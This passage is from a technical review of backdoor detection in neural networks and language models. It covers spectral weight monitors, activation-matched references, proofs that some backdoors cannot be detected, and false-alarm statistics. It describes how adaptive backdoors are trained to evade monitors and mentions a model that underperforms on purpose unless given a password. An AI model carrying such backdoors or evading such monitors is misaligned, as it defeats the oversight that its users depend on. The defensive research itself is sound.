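### Results on nine kinds of backdoor

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They simulated ordinary traffic with 50,000 conversations from two public collections, using the first 90% to set the ranges and the rest to measure false positives. The last four rows of the table are averages over several checkpoints (saved copies of a model).

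| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
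| All weights | Two words together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Detection reached 100% for four of the five LoRA backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the exception to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations and would have widened the normal ranges. When they repeated the experiment with three invented words, detection before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer barely changed, at 70%. Common words can therefore explain only part of the weak detection.

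Detection was less reliable for models with all their weights fine-tuned than for LoRA models. The backdoors in the fully fine-tuned models began to work at around step 250 of training, but the averages include checkpoints from steps 100 and 200. Excluding those checkpoints narrows the gap with LoRA but doesn't close it. Detection by the end of the answer is then 72% when the trigger is two words together and 80% when it is either of two words. Detection also varied widely within a single training run, and for one model it fell from 79% at step 300 to 17% at step 400, then rose to 41% at step 500.

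A likely reason for the gap is that full fine-tuning can spread a change over thousands of singular directions, while WeightWatch monitors only the top 20. Those 20 include every direction that a rank-16 adapter changes, but a backdoor from full fine-tuning might depend on the 30th or the 300th.

### What the base model contributes

Five of the models came from a public competition whose organisers had poisoned the human feedback used in training. Zhong and Raghunathan tried two alternatives on them. One takes the singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights. The other runs the base and fine-tuned models side by side and flags an input if the difference between their middle-layer activations is unusually large. The table shows the share of triggered prompts flagged before the model answers.

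| Model | Weight difference (false positives under 1%) | Fine-tuned weights alone (about 10%) | Size of activation difference (under 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7% | 97% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 100% | 41% | 12% |
| 4 | 100% | 6% | 52% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Without the base model, the monitor flagged triggered prompts for models 1 and 4 less often than it flagged ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that structure left over from the base model's initial weights hides the backdoor.

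The activation difference fails because fine-tuning also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, so harmful prompts produce large differences with or without a trigger. For model 3, the test flagged 72% of harmful prompts without a trigger and only 12% of those with one. Measuring separate directions helps because it can distinguish the effects of safety training from those of poisoning, while the length of the activation difference combines them.

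A value outside the normal range may not be a sign of tampering. Zhong and Raghunathan found that in popular instruction-tuned models, the conversations with the most extreme values included requests for marketing plans and many jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

### A false-positive bound that guarantees little

Zhong and Raghunathan prove a limit on false alarms. Take one direction, $n-1$ calibration conversations and one new ordinary conversation from the same source. Any of the $n$ is equally likely to contain the lowest value, so the new one does with probability $1/n$, and likewise for the highest. The chance that it falls outside the range is therefore $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance that it falls outside at least one range is at most

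$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has $32\times40=1{,}280$ directions. With 10,000 samples the bound is 25.6%, and lowering it to 1% would take 256,000. The actual experiments excluded the last three layers, kept separate ranges for the user's and the model's text, and calibrated on 45,000 conversations, which gives a bound of about 10% for a 32-layer model.

The observed rates were 0.20% to 1.04%, which the bound does not guarantee. The bound adds up the risks from all the directions as if no conversation triggered two false alarms. An unusual conversation probably exceeds many ranges at once, which reduces the total number of flagged conversations. The 0.01 margin also reduces that number.

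The proof holds only if new conversations come from the same distribution as the old ones. If a service adds a language or attracts a new kind of customer, the false-positive rate could exceed even the bound until the ranges adapt. More calibration data can also weaken detection, because the ranges can only widen. A single triggered conversation in that data could let the trigger go undetected from then on.

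### Unusual energy in low-variance directions

Without a base model, a monitor can define normal behaviour from clean inputs alone. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) applied an early version of this idea to adversarial images, which an attacker changes slightly so that an untampered classifier mislabels them. They whitened images by the covariance of ordinary ones and found that adversarial images had unusually large coefficients on the last principal components, where ordinary images hardly vary. The variance of those coefficients separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00 for a simple one-step attack on three image collections, and between 0.92 and 1.00 for an attack that takes many small steps.

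One of their results now looks suspect: on the handwritten digits of MNIST, every image from the one-step attack was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) explains why. The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and the last 74 of the 784 components, which mostly describe those pixels, hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Almost any change to the border therefore looks enormous after rescaling.

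CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on them. They used a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. This probably explains why their result conflicts with the earlier CIFAR-10 result. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to produce adversarial images with normal coefficients and failed on every MNIST digit and 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on MNIST by changing only the leading components.

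Later work uses low-variance components in other ways. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) randomly perturbs an image along them, reasoning that an adversarial image lies close to a boundary between classes, so a small change may alter its label. In *EigenShield*, Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2025) apply the spiked covariance model to models that process both images and text. They keep the directions whose eigenvalues stand out from the noise, remove the rest from each input, and report that fewer jailbreak images then succeed. In principle, an attack confined to the leading directions would pass through this filter.

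The idea has had more success with activations. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor how the activation changes from one layer to the next, $\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$, at the last token of the prompt. From 200 clean examples they estimate the mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of every entry, and score a new input by

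$$s_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert .$$

Dividing by $\sigma_\ell$ gives more weight to the entries that rarely vary, where Min and colleagues found the clearest anomalies. They use linear shrinkage to estimate a covariance only between the scores of the 28 to 48 layers, and combine the layers into one distance. They don't use eigenvectors of the activations, which would hardly be feasible with 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions because at least 3,897 eigenvalues would be zero.

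The tests covered 56 combinations of backdoor, task and model. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. These averages exclude two backdoored models that misbehaved even on clean inputs; including them raises the figures for the two affected architectures to 9.4% and 6.8%. The monitor also blocked 12% to 16% of clean inputs, more than ten times WeightWatch's false-positive rate, though the two rates were measured on different data.

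Min and colleagues applied the same score to untampered models and flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks based on a well-known role-play template. They also flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on Llama-3 and 92% on the larger of two Qwen models. The score evidently responds to inputs unlike the calibration examples, so a flag alone can't show whether the model has been tampered with or only the prompt is malicious.

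An attacker can also train a backdoor to look normal under such measures. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors based on similar distance measures had AUCs above 0.94 for a simple trigger but did little better than chance on a model trained to keep triggered and clean activations close together.

### Tracking the spectrum over a window of tokens

A single activation vector has no useful spectrum, so *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) stacks the activations of the most recent tokens, joining several layers into one long vector per token. As the model generates text, the method computes up to 22 features of the resulting spectrum, such as the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the entropy and the distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, uses the sequence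 of features to classify the output as normal or abnormal.

The AUC for detecting hallucination, meaning false or unsupported answers, was 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models. For detecting questions from an unfamiliar domain, it was 0.86 to 0.96. Ettori and colleagues did not test backdoors or any other tampering.

These results don't obviously carry over to tampering. Ettori and colleagues found that spectra moved closer to the noise baseline during hallucination, but a backdoor that adds a strong direction should move them further away. The network also learns from labelled examples of each kind of abnormality, which someone looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

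The Marchenko-Pastur law also describes such a window poorly. For 50 tokens in a single layer of 4,096 dimensions, unit-variance noise would put all 50 non-zero eigenvalues between about 65 and 101. Ettori and colleagues argue that normalisation inside the model leaves activations only weakly correlated, but others have measured power laws and dominant dimensions, which are evidence against this. The distance from the law can still help a classifier as a summary of how structured the window is, but it isn't a significance test.

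It is unclear how much the spectrum adds. On the largest LLaMA model, EigenTrack detected unfamiliar questions with an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.920 for a simple cosine distance that needed no labelled abnormal examples. The hallucination examples came from asking a model a question unrelated to the passage it had been given, so EigenTrack's network may partly have learned to recognise mismatched questions.

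*DUP* (2025) scores inputs for triggers by adding a spectral-signature term to a distance from clean activations, again with a clean set as the reference.

### Building a reference model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use no spectrum at all. They start from a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then run both models on a new prompt and add up the differences over all layers:

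$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\bigl(1-\cos(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x))\bigr).$$

Comparing activations with a matched reference resembles the simple activation difference that worked poorly for Zhong and Raghunathan, except that the matched reference has first learned most of what ordinary fine-tuning changed. A rough comparison is possible on two of the suspects, which are models 3 and 5 from the competition. The simple difference caught 12% and 20% of triggered prompts on these models, while WeightWatch caught all of them on both. With a matched reference, triggered prompts scored on average 65 and 95 standard deviations above harmless ones. Near-misses, which resemble triggered prompts but should not activate the backdoor, scored 8 and 6. The prompts and layers differed between the studies, so matching may not explain all of the improvement over the simple difference.

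Across all eight backdoors Haselhorst and colleagues tested, triggered prompts averaged 7 to 205 standard deviations above harmless ones. The method also detected a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice tests unless it received a password. The signal for political censorship was weaker, at 5.0 for one Chinese model and 0.85 for another.

Prompts near the trigger can also score highly, which may help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. One backdoor is triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and one about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest of 518 would typically be about 3 standard deviations above average, so only the Harry Potter group's score is clearly higher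 than chance would explain. This search doesn't work when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of this backdoor to keep activations close to those of the original public model. In one version, the score of the Harry Potter group fell by half, but the backdoor responded to only 48% of triggers instead of all of them. They call this analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor.

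WeightWatch needs the exact base model but adds little computation. Comparing each token with 1,280 directions takes about 5 million multiplications, less than 0.1% of those a 7-billion-parameter model already performs per token. A matched reference can start from a related model instead, but it requires a training run for every suspect model and a second model to process each prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues designed it for auditing a model before release. The method examines only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a backdoor that becomes active partway through an answer.

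Some services already speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the acceptance rate to detect active backdoors with almost no extra computation, and reports strong results on four types of backdoor and three model families. Because it monitors the output, it can detect triggers hidden in retrieved documents or system prompts as well as in the user's message. It would probably fail if the draft model had learned the same backdoor, for instance by training on the main model's triggered answers.

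## Tampering that spectral tests may be unable to detect

Many of the failures described so far can be fixed in practice, for example with more data, a better baseline or a different number of directions. Some tampering may remain undetectable even with such fixes. The weights can contain clear evidence of tampering that would take an infeasible amount of computation to find, or a tampered model can be so similar to a clean one that there is almost no evidence.

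### A spike confined to a few dimensions

Suppose a tester receives a weight matrix with $n$ rows and $p$ columns and knows that an honest trainer would have filled it with independent standard normal numbers. The noise baseline is then correct, which is rarely true for trained networks. If the matrix was tampered with, its rows instead have covariance $I+s\,vv^\top$, where $v$ is a secret unit vector with only $k$ non-zero entries. The tester has to decide whether the matrix was tampered with.

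The top eigenvalue does not use the sparsity of $v$, and reveals the spike only if $s$ exceeds $\sqrt{p/n}$. In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet (2013) studied how much a test can gain by using it. A tester with unlimited computation could search every set of $k$ dimensions for the largest variance, which works once $s$ is above roughly $\sqrt{k\log p/n}$, but there are soon too many sets to search. Berthet and Rigollet also analysed a test that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the problem size. This test needs a strength of roughly $\sqrt{k^2\log p/n}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt k$.

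The table applies this to 10,000 dimensions, 10,000 rows and 50 non-zero entries. The last column includes the logarithmic factors that *Sparse PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding* (Novikov, 2023) lists for each method, but still omits constants.

| Test | Strength needed, ignoring constants and logarithms | Value | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | $\sqrt{p/n}$ | 1 | 1 |
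| Best known fast tests | $k/\sqrt n$ | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited search | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 0.07 | 0.18 |

A spike of strength 0.45 with 50 equal entries shows why the fast tests do poorly. It adds $0.45/50=0.009$ to the covariance between any two of the 50 dimensions. The sampling error of each covariance is 0.01, so no single entry of the matrix stands out. But the entries together contain plenty of evidence, and a tester who knew the 50 dimensions would find the variance along $v$ to be about 32 standard errors above 1.

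A tester who doesn't know which entries are non-zero has about $3\times10^{135}$ sets to try. Pure noise could produce a set that reaches about 28 standard errors, so a full search would still find the spike, but only barely. With constants included, the limit for unlimited search in this example is about 0.4, and the gap is much narrower than the table suggests. (Berthet and Rigollet's formal guarantees have constants of 15 and 23 and don't cover matrices this small.) The gap widens with size. With a million dimensions, a million rows and 500 non-zero entries, $k/\sqrt n$ is still 0.5, but the limit for unlimited search falls to about 0.14.

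A tester can go beyond fast tests without resorting to full search. Novikov shows that the threshold can be lowered by roughly a factor of $\sqrt t$, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the exponent of the running time grows in proportion to $t$. Any constant-factor improvement is therefore possible in polynomial time, but in 10,000 dimensions each unit added to the exponent makes the test take 10,000 times as long.

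### Why better fast tests seem unlikely

The argument that fast tests can't do much better assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, as researchers believe, because a better fast test would also solve that problem. The problem starts with a graph in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes is linked. Someone may then have chosen $K$ nodes and linked them all to one another, and the task is to detect whether this happened. With 10,000 nodes, chance alone rarely produces a fully linked group of more than about 27, so an exhaustive search would detect a planted group of 50. According to the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect groups much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes, which is 100 here.

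The two problems are similar because a planted group raises a small block of entries in the table of links, and a sparse spike does the same in the covariance matrix. The hard part of both problems is finding the block.

Berthet and Rigollet proved their version for tests that must work on a broad class of distributions, which leaves open whether an easier test exists for exactly Gaussian data. Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, settled this for a formulation very close to the one above. If the conjecture holds, no fast test can detect spikes weaker than about $k/\sqrt n$ when $k$ is well below both $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt p$. For very sparse spikes, their proof needs only a much weaker form of the conjecture. As evidence for the conjecture, they cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail on planted clique. All these results describe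 how difficulty grows with size, so they can't establish that a spike in one particular matrix is undetectable.

### What this proves about simple networks

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, apply these ideas to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. The tester has white-box access, meaning they see every weight and all the training data. For a network of rectified linear units in which training sets only a final threshold, they argue that if the planted clique conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test can distinguish untampered random weights from weights with a sparse spike. The methods of Tran and Hayase and their colleagues would therefore be unable to detect the spike.

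The other white-box result concerns a network of random cosine features. The hidden pattern is periodic, so it leaves the covariance practically unchanged, and no eigenvalue rises however much data the tester has. Detecting the pattern with any efficient method would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which much of modern cryptography relies.

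The argument for rectified linear units is only a sketch. One of its lemmas covers spikes of any constant strength with any number of non-zero entries up to about $\sqrt p$, but the claim of undetectability is sound only for the weaker spikes in Brennan and Bresler's hard region. For example, in a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, a spike of strength 1 with 16 non-zero entries adds 0.0625 to the variance of each of the 16 corresponding columns. This is more than four times the sampling error of 0.014, so a tester could find the spike by comparing the columns' variances.

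Spikes that weak also give an attacker little power in this network. The output grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the neurons' weighted sums, which a spike of strength $s$ multiplies by at most $\sqrt{1+s}$. A spike of strength 0.45 therefore increases the output by at most 20%, the same effect as making any input vector 20% longer in an untampered network.

### Directions that every classifier already has

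These proofs don't cover trained weights, which are not independent Gaussian numbers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse-spike argument to pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that no efficient test can detect spikes much weaker than $k\sqrt{\log p/n}$. The proof compares the tampered model with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added to its weights. Anyone who had the original weights would see that someone had changed them, but under this assumption they couldn't tell whether the change was only noise.

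Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that such a noisy reference is not a natural distribution of trained weights. Any classifier must learn directions that separate its classes, and an attacker who exploits one of these adds nothing foreign to the model. An eigenvalue above the Marchenko-Pastur edge could therefore reflect a learned feature just as well as tampering, and Eggen and colleagues say there is no general way to tell the difference.

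Outlier eigenvalues are common in clean networks, and counting them may not reveal tampering. Eggen and colleagues cite earlier work on a related matrix, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, that found as many outliers as classes. If tampering only strengthens an existing direction, the number of outliers can stay the same.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that in some settings no practical test can detect their tampering in a trained network. The proof they refer to applies to the random one-layer network. In the conjecture, the tester has one set of weights and no clean model for comparison, and must decide whether the weights came from a distribution of clean weights or one of tampered weights, without knowing either distribution. They expect detection to fail even if the tester knows the strength of the spike and can estimate its direction,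 but they don't specify the range of strengths for which this should hold.

A sparse spike is hard to detect because the tester has to search for it. When the tester can estimate the direction, the only candidates are the directions between pairs of classes, and a ten-class model has just 45 pairs. The difficulty is then mainly that the tester does not know how much variance clean models have along those directions. The results on planted clique do not address this problem.

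The experiments covered two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, on four data sets. Over 16 combinations of model, data set and class pair, triggered images reached the attacker's class 93% of the time on average. The same images fooled the clean models 53% of the time on average, ranging from 0% to 96%. This supports the claim that exploitable directions already exist in clean models, and means that tampering accounts for less than half of the attack's average success. ResNet-18 lost about 4 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on average and 9 in one case, although Eggen and colleagues call the loss minimal. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a loss of that size. The transformers lost at most 3 points.

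They did not try any spectral tests as defences. They pruned, fine-tuned, clipped and added noise to the weights, and ran two methods that try to reconstruct the trigger, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv. Their claim that spectral tests would fail therefore rests on argument alone. The experiments produced both clean and tampered models, so it would be fairly simple to check how often the two can be distinguished by the spectrum of the altered layer or by the variance along class-separating directions.

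### Why every detector needs an assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about training data without using cryptography. Methods from robust statistics can find outliers because they rely on assumptions about the clean data. SPECTRE, for example, assumes that clean activations are roughly Gaussian, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

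In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. But a photographer who liked dressing up cats could have contributed the same pictures innocently. The two data sets would be identical, as would the activations and spectra of a model trained on them, so no test of the data or the model could distinguish the attacker from the photographer. Natural backdoors pose the same problem. Adding a tennis ball to an image pushes ImageNet models towards the class "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes CIFAR-10 models towards "deer".

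Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector depends on an assumption about the data or the attack, and they describe how each common one can fail:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have clearly different activations | An attacker who knows the defence keeps them similar |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
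| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned examples have plausible labels and teach the model something useful |
| The features a model needs appear in more examples than an attacker can alter | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

Spectral methods for training data rely on the first of these, which held better for the CIFAR-10 photographs than for the traffic signs.

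Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(j)$ be the average output of a model on examples with some feature when $j$ of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is $g(j+1)-g(j)$, the effect of adding one more training example that has it. They estimated the strength of a small red square in 1% of CIFAR-10 images by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection algorithm uses an approximation that takes less computation.

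This assumption has the advantage of concerning what makes a backdoor work. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so a defender has no reason to flag the trigger instead. Variance in activation space isn't tied to the attack in this way, since activations can vary a great deal along a direction that barely affects the output. However, the strongest feature in a clean data set is legitimate, and removing the examples that contain it may remove something the model needs. An attacker might also be satisfied with a trigger that is only the second-strongest feature.

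### When unlimited computation does not help

A sparse spike is hidden only from testers with limited computation. For one class of deep networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that tampered and honest models have almost the same distribution, which limits every test, however long it runs. The paper measures the difference by the total variation distance, which is the most by which any test's chance of flagging a tampered model can exceed its chance of flagging an honest one. If the first layer compresses $N$ input numbers into $m$, this distance is at most about $\sqrt{m/N}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a limit of 10 percentage points.

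The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that training never changes. The remaining layers together must be bi-Lipschitz, which means that the ratio between a change in their output and the change in input that caused it stays between two fixed positive numbers. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

This kind of backdoor also differs from the others in that it lets the trainer take any input and find a different one for which the network gives almost the same output. The trainer could, for example, make a system that compares images treat two different images as a match, but can't use the backdoor to force an answer of their choice.

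An exhaustive search would not expose the tampering, because compression in the first layer makes such pairs of inputs unavoidable even in honest networks of this type. In a tampered network, the malicious trainer knows a pair from the start, while anyone else would have to solve a hard lattice problem to find one nearly as close. A trainer can also use this property legitimately, by revealing a pair to prove that they made the model.

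Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that manipulate the cosine network of Goldwasser and colleagues at least as well as someone with the secret can. The tampering is undetectable under the lattice assumption, but it gives the attacker no ability that others lack.

### Which attackers meet these conditions

The strongest results assume that the attacker controls the random numbers in a layer that is never trained. Most modern networks train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training. The results therefore apply to a dishonest company that trains a model with such a layer for a client, but much less clearly to someone who uploads a fine-tuned language model.

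They apply even less to an attacker who can only poison training data. Goldwasser and colleagues say such attacks are probably detectable, citing the spectral results of Tran and colleagues. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attacks in which the model can learn the secret rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn efficiently, the model can't learn it either.

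Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule depended on a random key that made it computationally hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's proof is only partly reassuring, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone auditing a model for the first time usually doesn't have. The proof is also about reconstructing the trigger rule once the defender has those examples, so it doesn't show that a spectral test, or any other test, can discover that a backdoor exists.

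### References and removal

A trusted reference can remove the difficulty. If the client supplies the random seed for an untrained layer, they can regenerate the honest weights and subtract them from the ones delivered. Any spike then shows up, however weak or sparse, because no noise is left to hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues mention two other options. The trainer could prove that the random numbers came from the right distribution, or several independent servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as one server is honest. These measures suit a client who specifies the whole training procedure and only rents the computers, but they do not help someone who buys a finished model and has no say in how it was trained.

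Trained layers have no single correct set of weights to subtract, so the reference has to be a group of clean models. Eggen and colleagues rule out this comparison by assuming that the customer lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train those models, but a large platform would have all three.

A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it, and both Goldwasser and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues call for more work on this. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which averages the classifier's answers on several noisy copies of each input. If the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes, inputs with and without the trigger receive nearly the same answer, whatever the weights contain. The defender therefore needs an upper limit on the size of the trigger, and a trigger that exceeds this limit can still work. More noise protects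 against larger triggers but makes the classifier less accurate.

Averaging doesn't address the tampering that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, where the network already gives nearly the same output for inputs it should distinguish, because averaging makes the outputs for similar inputs more alike.

Retraining is a more general remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning would remove their backdoor, since in the limit it amounts to training the model again, but five passes through the data did not remove it.

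## Judging a detector's results

Most of the models a detector flags can be clean even if it made no errors in testing. This can happen when the test included few clean models, and it is especially likely when tampering is rare among the models the defender screens.

### What zero false alarms can show

Suppose a detector would wrongly flag a fraction $f$ of all clean adapters. The chance that it flags none of $n$ randomly chosen ones is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $f$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

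$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean adapters, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ for $n$ above about 20. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms on 50 benign adapters for each model, so the true rate for each could be anywhere from zero to about 5.8%. Lelle's main comparison included four clean adapters, so even with no false alarms the rate could be as high as 53%.

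Lelle's threshold was also the highest value among those four adapters, so it could not have flagged any of them. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of exceeding the threshold.

These limits assume that the test adapters are a random sample of those the detector will be used on. The 50 benign adapters came from only four data sets. If false alarms depend mainly on what an adapter was trained to do, the 50 adapters may provide little more information than four would, and the formula does not account for this.

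Small tests also tend to make a detector look better than it is, because they usually miss rare errors. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of clean adapters has a 36% chance of flagging none of 50. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) warns that malware scanner tests with fewer than 100,000 samples give over-optimistic results when the true false-alarm rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Collecting that many files is feasible, but training that many clean adapters would be very expensive.

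### When tampering is rare

Suppose a platform screens 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are poisoned, and the detector catches all 10. The table gives the worst case consistent with each test record.

| Clean adapters tested, no false alarms | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,990 clean adapters | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 5,266 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 581 | 1.7% |
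| 300 | 1.0% | 99 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 50% |

With 50 clean adapters tested, there could be about 580 false alarms, and fewer than 2 in 100 flags would be correct. The detector would still be useful because it would reduce the number of adapters to investigate from 10,000 to 591. A flag multiplies the odds of tampering by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, about 17 here, so it would raise odds of 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 58.

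In security research, the base-rate fallacy means judging a detector only by its low false-alarm rate and forgetting how rare its target is. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces warnings about it to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. Data mining methods were popular for this at the time, but Erbacher says none proved viable, because none got its false-alarm rate below one in a thousand. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same problem in practice. Its detector of malicious commands produced far more false alarms than expected on live data from many clients, and making it less sensitive risked missing real attacks.

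False alarms are also a problem for monitors of live inputs. For one backdoor, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor caught every conversation that contained the trigger but also flagged 0.36% of ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the trigger, the monitor would raise about 36 false alarms for every correct one.

### Ten attacks and three kinds of trace

A detector's test results also depend on which attacks the researchers tried. In an October 2026 study, Tajalli and colleagues examined ten attacks on image classifiers, using four data sets. For each attack, they measured how much the trigger changes the image, how far triggered activations separate from clean ones, and how much the backdoor depends on a few channels (groups of neurons).

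Measures of the same kind of trace mostly ranked attacks similarly by how conspicuous they were, with average rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.69 within a data set. The correlation was −0.09 between input and activation measures and −0.28 between input and weight measures, so a nearly invisible trigger can still leave a clear trace inside the network. Activation and weight measures were more closely correlated, at 0.42. Part of this correlation seems to come from failed attacks, which tend to leave little trace anywhere. In the pooled data sets, it fell from 0.35 to 0.29 when Tajalli and colleagues left out attacks that succeeded less than 60% of the time.

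Two of the ten attacks are adaptive, meaning they were designed to keep poisoned activations close to clean ones. They left smaller traces in the activations but succeeded less reliably. Most of the failures came from Adap-Patch, which succeeded more than 70% of the time in only one of eight combinations of data set and poisoning rate. The other adaptive attack, Adap-Blend, succeeded more than 80% of the time in six of those combinations.

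In one of those six, on the CIFAR-100 image collection with 5% of the data poisoned, Adap-Blend succeeded 91% of the time. Its silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap, was 0.04. A simple patch trigger scored 0.51 in the same setting. So an attacker can sometimes hide in the activations without losing much success. (These scores come from t-SNE plots, so a covariance test might still find the attack.)

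An attacker who knows what separation a test measures can train the model to reduce it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not adapt to their detector, so their perfect result may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

Tajalli and colleagues made most of their measurements on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but also trained eight of the attacks on VGG16, another convolutional network, and on a small vision transformer. They ranked the attacks on each network by how clearly the activations separated. About 87% of pairs of attacks were in the same order on the two convolutional networks (a Kendall correlation of 0.73), but only about 68% were in the same order on ResNet-18 and the transformer (0.35). Chance would give 50%, and with eight attacks, a correlation of 0.35 is not clearly different from zero.

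Two attacks that succeeded at least 98% of the time on ResNet-18 succeeded only 22% and 3% of the time on the transformer, which explains some of the disagreement. Even so, detection results from convolutional networks are weak evidence about transformers, which most language models use.

### Flagging a model without finding the backdoor

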